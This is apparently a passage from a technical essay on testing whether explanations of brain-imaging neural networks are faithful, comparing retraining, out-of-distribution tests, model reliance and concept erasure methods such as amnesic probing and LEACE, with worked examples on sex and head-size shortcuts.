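Scan date has the largest effect in the brain-age model, but it is hard to classify. The ages in the dataset average 54.3 years, whereas *Functional connectivity between interoceptive brain regions is associated with distinct health‐related domains* gives an average of 63 for 19,020 participants in UK Biobank's imaging study. This strengthens the earlier suspicion that the recorded ages are ages at recruitment, which would make people scanned later older than recorded. The direction of the effect would be a quick check, but squaring T to get χ² removes the sign. Ordinary ageing could explain at least part of the dependence if later scans led to higher predictions, but not if they led to lower ones. In that case, a change in the scanner or in the people who came to be scanned would be a more likely cause.

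## Do the tests describe the model that was explained and the concept that was named?

Retraining produces a new model, so the results are only indirect evidence about the original. Out-of-distribution testing uses the original model, but neither method can separate a named concept from traits correlated with it. For example, the binge-drinking network may have relied on head size rather than sex.

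### The model or the data

In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) use an American health survey to show that a feature can be important in one sense and irrelevant in another. They trained a linear model that used participants' age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not their BMI, to predict whether they would die within five years. They then explained the predictions with Shapley values, which here divide among the features the difference between one person's prediction and the average prediction.

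The interventional version of these values breaks the correlations between features. For a linear model, it gives feature i the value

$$\phi_i = \beta_i (x_i - \mu_i)$$

where β is the feature's coefficient, x the person's value and μ the average value. BMI has no coefficient in this model, so it scores 0 for everyone. The observational version keeps the correlations. Learning someone's BMI changes what one expects their waist to measure, and therefore what one expects the model to predict, so BMI gets some of the credit.

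Chen and colleagues call the interventional version true to the model and the observational version true to the data, and argue that the choice depends on the purpose. Someone refused a loan wants to know what would change the bank's decision. When the researchers reset up to ten of each applicant's features to the average, in order of importance, the predicted risk of default fell much further with the interventional ranking than with the observational one. A biologist looking for the genes behind a drug response cares less about any particular model. In a simulation where 40 of 1,000 genes determined the response, the observational values identified more of those genes than the interventional values did.

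Retraining is closer to being true to the data, since it measures what a certain kind of network can learn from a sample. Retraining suits the binge-drinking study, which asked whether older people's scans contain a signature of binge drinking. It suits the brain-age model less well, because researchers would use that particular model to measure patients, so they need to know how its existing weights behave.

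### Equally accurate models can rely on different things

Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, make the distinction precise. They define the reliance of a model f on a variable as

$$\operatorname{MR}(f) = \frac{e_{\text{switch}}(f)}{e_{\text{orig}}(f)}$$

A model's reliance on a variable is its average error after the variable's values have been swapped between people at random, divided by its average error on ordinary data. A ratio of 1 means no reliance, and a ratio of 2 means that scrambling the variable doubles the error. Fisher and colleagues use a separate term, "algorithm reliance", for the retraining comparison. That comparison involves two models, so it doesn't measure how much either of them relies on the variable.

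Suppose two brain measurements always agree with each other, and each correlates with age at 0.8. One model predicts age from the first measurement and another from the second. On a standardised scale, both have a mean squared error of 0.36. Scrambling the first measurement raises the first model's error to 1.64 but doesn't change the second model's. Reliance on the first measurement, calculated as the scrambled error divided by the original error, is therefore 4.6 for the first model and 1 for the second. If researchers remove the first measurement and retrain, the error is still 0.36, whichever model they started with.

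Fisher and colleagues therefore propose calculating the lowest and highest reliance on a variable among all models of a given kind that predict about equally well. In the example, the range runs from 1 to at least 4.6. If the lowest value is well above 1, every good model must use the variable, including one that nobody can inspect. Fisher and colleagues applied this idea to COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending, and concluded that race and sex were probably not the dominant factors in it. This conclusion depends on the assumption that at least one of their own good models relies on race and sex as much as COMPAS does.

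By the same logic, a fall in accuracy after retraining is evidence about the original network. If that network had ignored sex and everything related to it, the same weights should have worked about as well on the balanced sample, and retraining could have found them. Instead, accuracy fell almost to chance. This argument assumes that retraining was as successful as the original training at finding a good network.

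Switching values between people is impossible for a concept like sex, because a scan has no separate entry for it. Even where switching is possible, it can create combinations that rarely occur, such as a very high BMI with a very small waist. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) points out that a model must then extrapolate beyond its training data. An OOD test built from real people avoids this problem, though it can only use combinations that exist in the cohort.

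### A second architecture

Fisher and colleagues describe calculating the full range of reliance for neural networks as an open problem. A rough substitute is to train networks of different designs on the same data and audit each one. Rane and colleagues did this on a small scale for binge drinking, using the network design from their brain-age model.

This second network started from random weights, whereas the original had already learned visual features from videos. The second network was slightly more accurate (61.2% versus 60.0%). ICON attributed about 46% of the variance in the second network's output to sex, compared with about 40% for the original. Rane and colleagues conclude that the shortcut comes from the data, not the architecture.

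The result supports that conclusion, since neither the original design nor its pretraining was necessary for sex to dominate. It also makes it more likely that retraining was informative about the original network, because different networks trained on this sample seem to rely on similar information. But it doesn't independently confirm that this information is sex, because the researchers used ICON both times, on the same people and with the same list of concepts. If ICON mislabeled a correlated trait as sex in one network, it would probably do so in the other.

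They also don't report training the second design on the balanced sample. If its accuracy also fell to about 53%, the original fall would be less likely to result from training settings that happened to suit only one design. Another easy check would be to compare the two networks' outputs separately among men and among women. If both networks detect a real trace of alcohol, they should tend to agree about which men are drinkers and which women are. Agreement could also come from a shared clue such as BMI, but a lack of agreement would count against a common drinking signal.

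### Deleting a concept from the trained network

Researchers can avoid retraining by leaving the weights alone and editing the numbers that a layer computes. In Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, this method tests which grammatical properties the language model BERT uses to predict words. They train a linear probe to predict a property from the layer and remove the direction the probe uses. Then they pass the edited representation to the rest of the network and measure how its predictions change. If w is the probe's direction, scaled to length 1, the edited representation is

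$$h' = h - (w \cdot h)\,w = (I - ww^\top)h$$

This projection removes the representation's component along w and leaves every direction at right angles to w unchanged. A new probe can often still predict the property from what remains, so Elazar and colleagues repeat the procedure until a probe does barely better than always guessing the most common label. As a control, they delete the same number of random directions. BERT's layer has 768 numbers, and its word accuracy was about 94% before any deletion.

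| Property deleted | Probe accuracy before deletion | Directions deleted | Word accuracy after deletion | After deleting random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Type of name (person, place, etc.) | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |

The probe could easily find phrase starts, but deleting this information did not reduce accuracy, which is good evidence that the rest of the network hardly used it for this task. When the researchers hid the words BERT had to predict, as in its training, the same deletion reduced accuracy slightly, from 57.7% to 56.9%. A concept can therefore matter in only some uses of a network.

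The result for grammatical relations is much less informative because removing 738 of 768 directions destroys almost everything. Deleting random directions was nearly as harmful, and with the words hidden, accuracy was 4.7% after either kind of deletion.

Repeated projection also makes unnecessary changes to the representation, according to Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*. *LEACE* (2023) provides a more economical formula. For a concept with two groups, such as men and women, it removes a single direction:

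$$r(h) = h - \delta\,\frac{\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu)}{\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1}\delta}$$

Here δ is the difference between the men's and women's average representations, μ is the overall average, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the layer's numbers. The edit gives the two groups the same average representation. The paper proves that no linear probe can do better than giving everyone the same answer if and only if these group averages are equal. Among linear edits that make them equal, this one minimizes the average squared change to the representation.

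### Why deletion damages correlated concepts

Even the smallest sufficient edit can worsen the predictions of a network that never used the concept. The imaginary binge-drinking network from earlier computes two numbers, a for alcohol's effect and b for head size, and predicts drinking from a alone. Let a be 1 for drinkers and −1 for controls, and let b be standardised, with a correlation of 0.6 with sex. Men are more likely to drink, so men and women differ on average in a as well as in b. Applying the formula replaces a with about 0.91a − 0.35b. The prediction now falls as head size rises, and its correlation with drinking drops from 1 to 0.93. A researcher seeing this drop might wrongly conclude that the network had relied on sex.

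The problem is worst when sex is deleted from the prediction itself. The prediction is a single number, so it has only one direction. If it correlates with sex at all, deleting sex removes that direction and gives everyone the same prediction.

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, explain why this happens in general. Let Z be the concept and W the outcome, and let q be the share of people with the outcome. Then

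$$\operatorname{Cov}(h,Z) = (1-q)\,c_0 + q\,c_1 + q(1-q)(\rho_1-\rho_0)(\mu_1-\mu_0)$$

Here c₀ and c₁ are the covariances between the layer and the concept among people without and with the outcome. Between those two groups, ρ₁ − ρ₀ is the difference in how common the concept is, and μ₁ − μ₀ is the difference in average representation. The last term is therefore nonzero whenever the concept and the outcome are related and the layer has a linear signal for the outcome. LEACE sets the sum to zero, so it has to remove the outcome signal or offset it with a new link to the concept inside at least one group. In the imaginary network, it offsets the signal by lowering the prediction for people with larger heads.

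He and colleagues also examined a strong relation of this kind in 19,237 chest X-rays from a New Zealand hospital. About 88% of the images with a chest tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without one. Deleting the tube from three networks' representations made the collapsed lung harder for a linear model to detect, but the tube remained detectable among patients with the same diagnosis.

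Their remedy deletes only c₀ and c₁, the differences that remain among people with the same outcome. This recovered most of the lost performance on the X-rays. In the imaginary network, it would delete b and leave every prediction unchanged, which is the correct result for a network that doesn't use sex. He and colleagues designed the method to protect patients' privacy when hospitals share representations, but it also looks promising as a test of reliance.

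It wouldn't protect other correlated concepts, though. In the photograph experiments by Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues, the vectors for sink and toilet had a cosine similarity of 0.44. Deleting the sink vector would therefore remove 0.44², or about 19%, of the squared length of the toilet vector. Deleting sex from a brain network could similarly remove some of its information about head size or BMI.

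Deletion can also remove too little. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) notes that a non-linear model can still recover a concept after linear deletion, and the later layers of a deep network are non-linear. This matters less at the second-to-last layer, because only a weighted sum follows, so men and women must have the same average output after deletion there. For edits at earlier layers, the LEACE paper describes deleting the concept at every layer in turn.

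The edited representation may also be unlike any that the network computes for a real scan, and the prediction might change only for that reason. Avitan and Goldberg (2026) try to reduce this problem in *MANCE* by restricting the edits to the region where natural representations lie.

Random directions aren't a sufficient control for these problems, because a random direction is seldom strongly related to the outcome. For the binge-drinking network, a better control would be to delete another trait that correlates with drinking at about 0.23 but that the network has no plausible way of using. If deleting that trait did as much harm as deleting sex, the harm from deleting sex wouldn't be evidence that the network relies on sex. Rane and colleagues didn't run a deletion test, but they suggest future work could edit networks along the directions ICON finds.

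### Sex or head size?

A network can use a person's sex only through the physical differences associated with it. Balancing a sample by sex weakens the link between all of those differences and the outcome. The list of concepts in the UK Biobank experiments included BMI but neither height nor head size, so sex was the closest listed concept to either.

The ICON score for sex is about what head size alone could produce. Suppose, for illustration, that men's heads are on average 1.5 standard deviations larger than women's, and that each sex's head sizes follow a bell curve. Sex and head size then correlate at 0.6. If a network's output were simply head size, ICON would attribute 0.6², or 36%, of its variance to sex, close to the 40% that Rane and colleagues found. Such a network would identify sex correctly 77% of the time and drinking about 56%. The real network identified drinking correctly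 about 59% of the time in the run they explained, so head size alone probably doesn't fully explain its predictions, but the ICON score isn't evidence for sex over head size as the explanation.

Head size is a less likely explanation because UK Biobank's software had removed the skull and warped every brain to fit a standard template, which eliminates most differences in overall size. Some trace of size could survive, perhaps in folds that the warp failed to align or in the slight blur from stretching a small brain.

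Achara and colleagues trained networks to recognise sex in three brain-imaging datasets, without warping the scans to a template. The networks' F1 scores, which penalise both missed cases and false alarms, were between 0.87 and 0.94. But the researchers didn't match men and women for head size, so these scores can't show how well a network would do without using head size as a cue.

A better design would measure head size on the scans before warping and select held-out men and women with the same distribution of head sizes. It would keep the natural proportions of men, 61.5% among drinkers and 38.5% among controls. Sex would then still predict drinking, but head size wouldn't, as long as head size is linked to drinking only through sex. The unchanged network's accuracy should fall to about 50% if it relied on head size, but stay near 60% if it recognised sex from other features.

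With a gap of 1.5 standard deviations, matching would keep about 45% of the people, or roughly 560 of the 1,246 in the auditing dataset. The standard error would then be about 2 points, so a fall of 10 points would be easy to detect.

A second test set would instead have equal numbers of men and women in both groups, but within each sex the drinkers would have larger heads than the controls. A network that used head size would do better than chance on this set, while one that used only other signs of sex would not. Training new networks on similar samples would show which of the two clues the scans contain.

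Researchers can match people on only so many traits, because each extra trait leaves fewer suitable people. Men and women may also differ in height, diet, smoking and how much they drink on each occasion.

Whether the network used sex or head size makes little difference to the conclusion that it mostly didn't detect alcohol. The distinction matters more for fixing the network, because correcting for head size would help only if the network used head size. Such a network would tend to misclassify large-headed women as drinkers.

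### Shortcuts that aren't on the list

Testing a list of concepts cannot rule out every shortcut a model might use. Suppose radiographers put extra padding around older people's heads to keep them still, the padding subtly changes the image, and nobody records its use. Let A be standardised age and P be 1 for people with padding and −1 for people without it. A and P have a correlation of 0.4, and a brain-age model predicts 0.8A + 0.2P. If age has a standard deviation of 7.5 years, the model's predictions are three years higher for people with padding than for people of the same age without it.

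If padding is unrelated to blood pressure, income and the other listed concepts among people of the same age, every validation test of those concepts can be negative. ICON would attribute about 96% of the variance in the predictions to age and leave only 4% unexplained. A shortcut within a small unexplained share can therefore still distort a comparison between patients and controls.

A large unexplained share doesn't prove that a shortcut exists either. In the skin-cancer experiment, about 55% of the output variance was unexplained for the network that had never seen the planted lens, compared with 42% for the network that relied on it. This is probably because the lens was on the list of concepts, so learning to use it moved variance into the explained part. The unexplained share therefore can't be used to rank models by safety.

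It is more useful as a reason to investigate further. Researchers could subtract what age and the listed concepts explain from the predictions, then compare the scans with the largest remaining values. They could also scan the same people twice within a few days. The unexplained part is mostly measurement noise if it changes at random between the scans, but if it stays the same, it reflects something stable about the person or the scanning procedure, possibly early disease or an unlisted shortcut. Changing one part of the procedure at a time, such as the padding, would help separate these possibilities.

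Testing the model on scans from a new hospital is a poor way to check any one concept, but it may expose a shortcut that nobody thought to record, unless the shortcut exists at both hospitals.

### The four tests compared

| Test | What it holds fixed | What it estimates | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | The network's design and, ideally, its training settings and sample size | How accurate this kind of network can be when the concept no longer helps | Accuracy can survive because the new network uses a redundant clue, or fall because training went worse or the real signal became weaker |
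| OOD test | The trained network and the distribution of the outcome | How much the original network's accuracy depends on the usual link between concept and outcome | It can miss small effects and errors that cancel out in the average, and it is impossible when too few people break the usual pattern |
| Conditional independence test | The trained network, with the outcome and other listed concepts held fixed statistically | Whether predictions still vary with the concept among otherwise similar people | It can flag a legitimate effect such as real brain ageing, give a false alarm if its regressions fit badly, or miss effects that cancel out |
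| Deletion from a layer | The scans and the network's weights | How predictions change when a layer loses its linear trace of the concept | It can damage the outcome signal and correlated concepts, or leave a non-linear trace that later layers still use |
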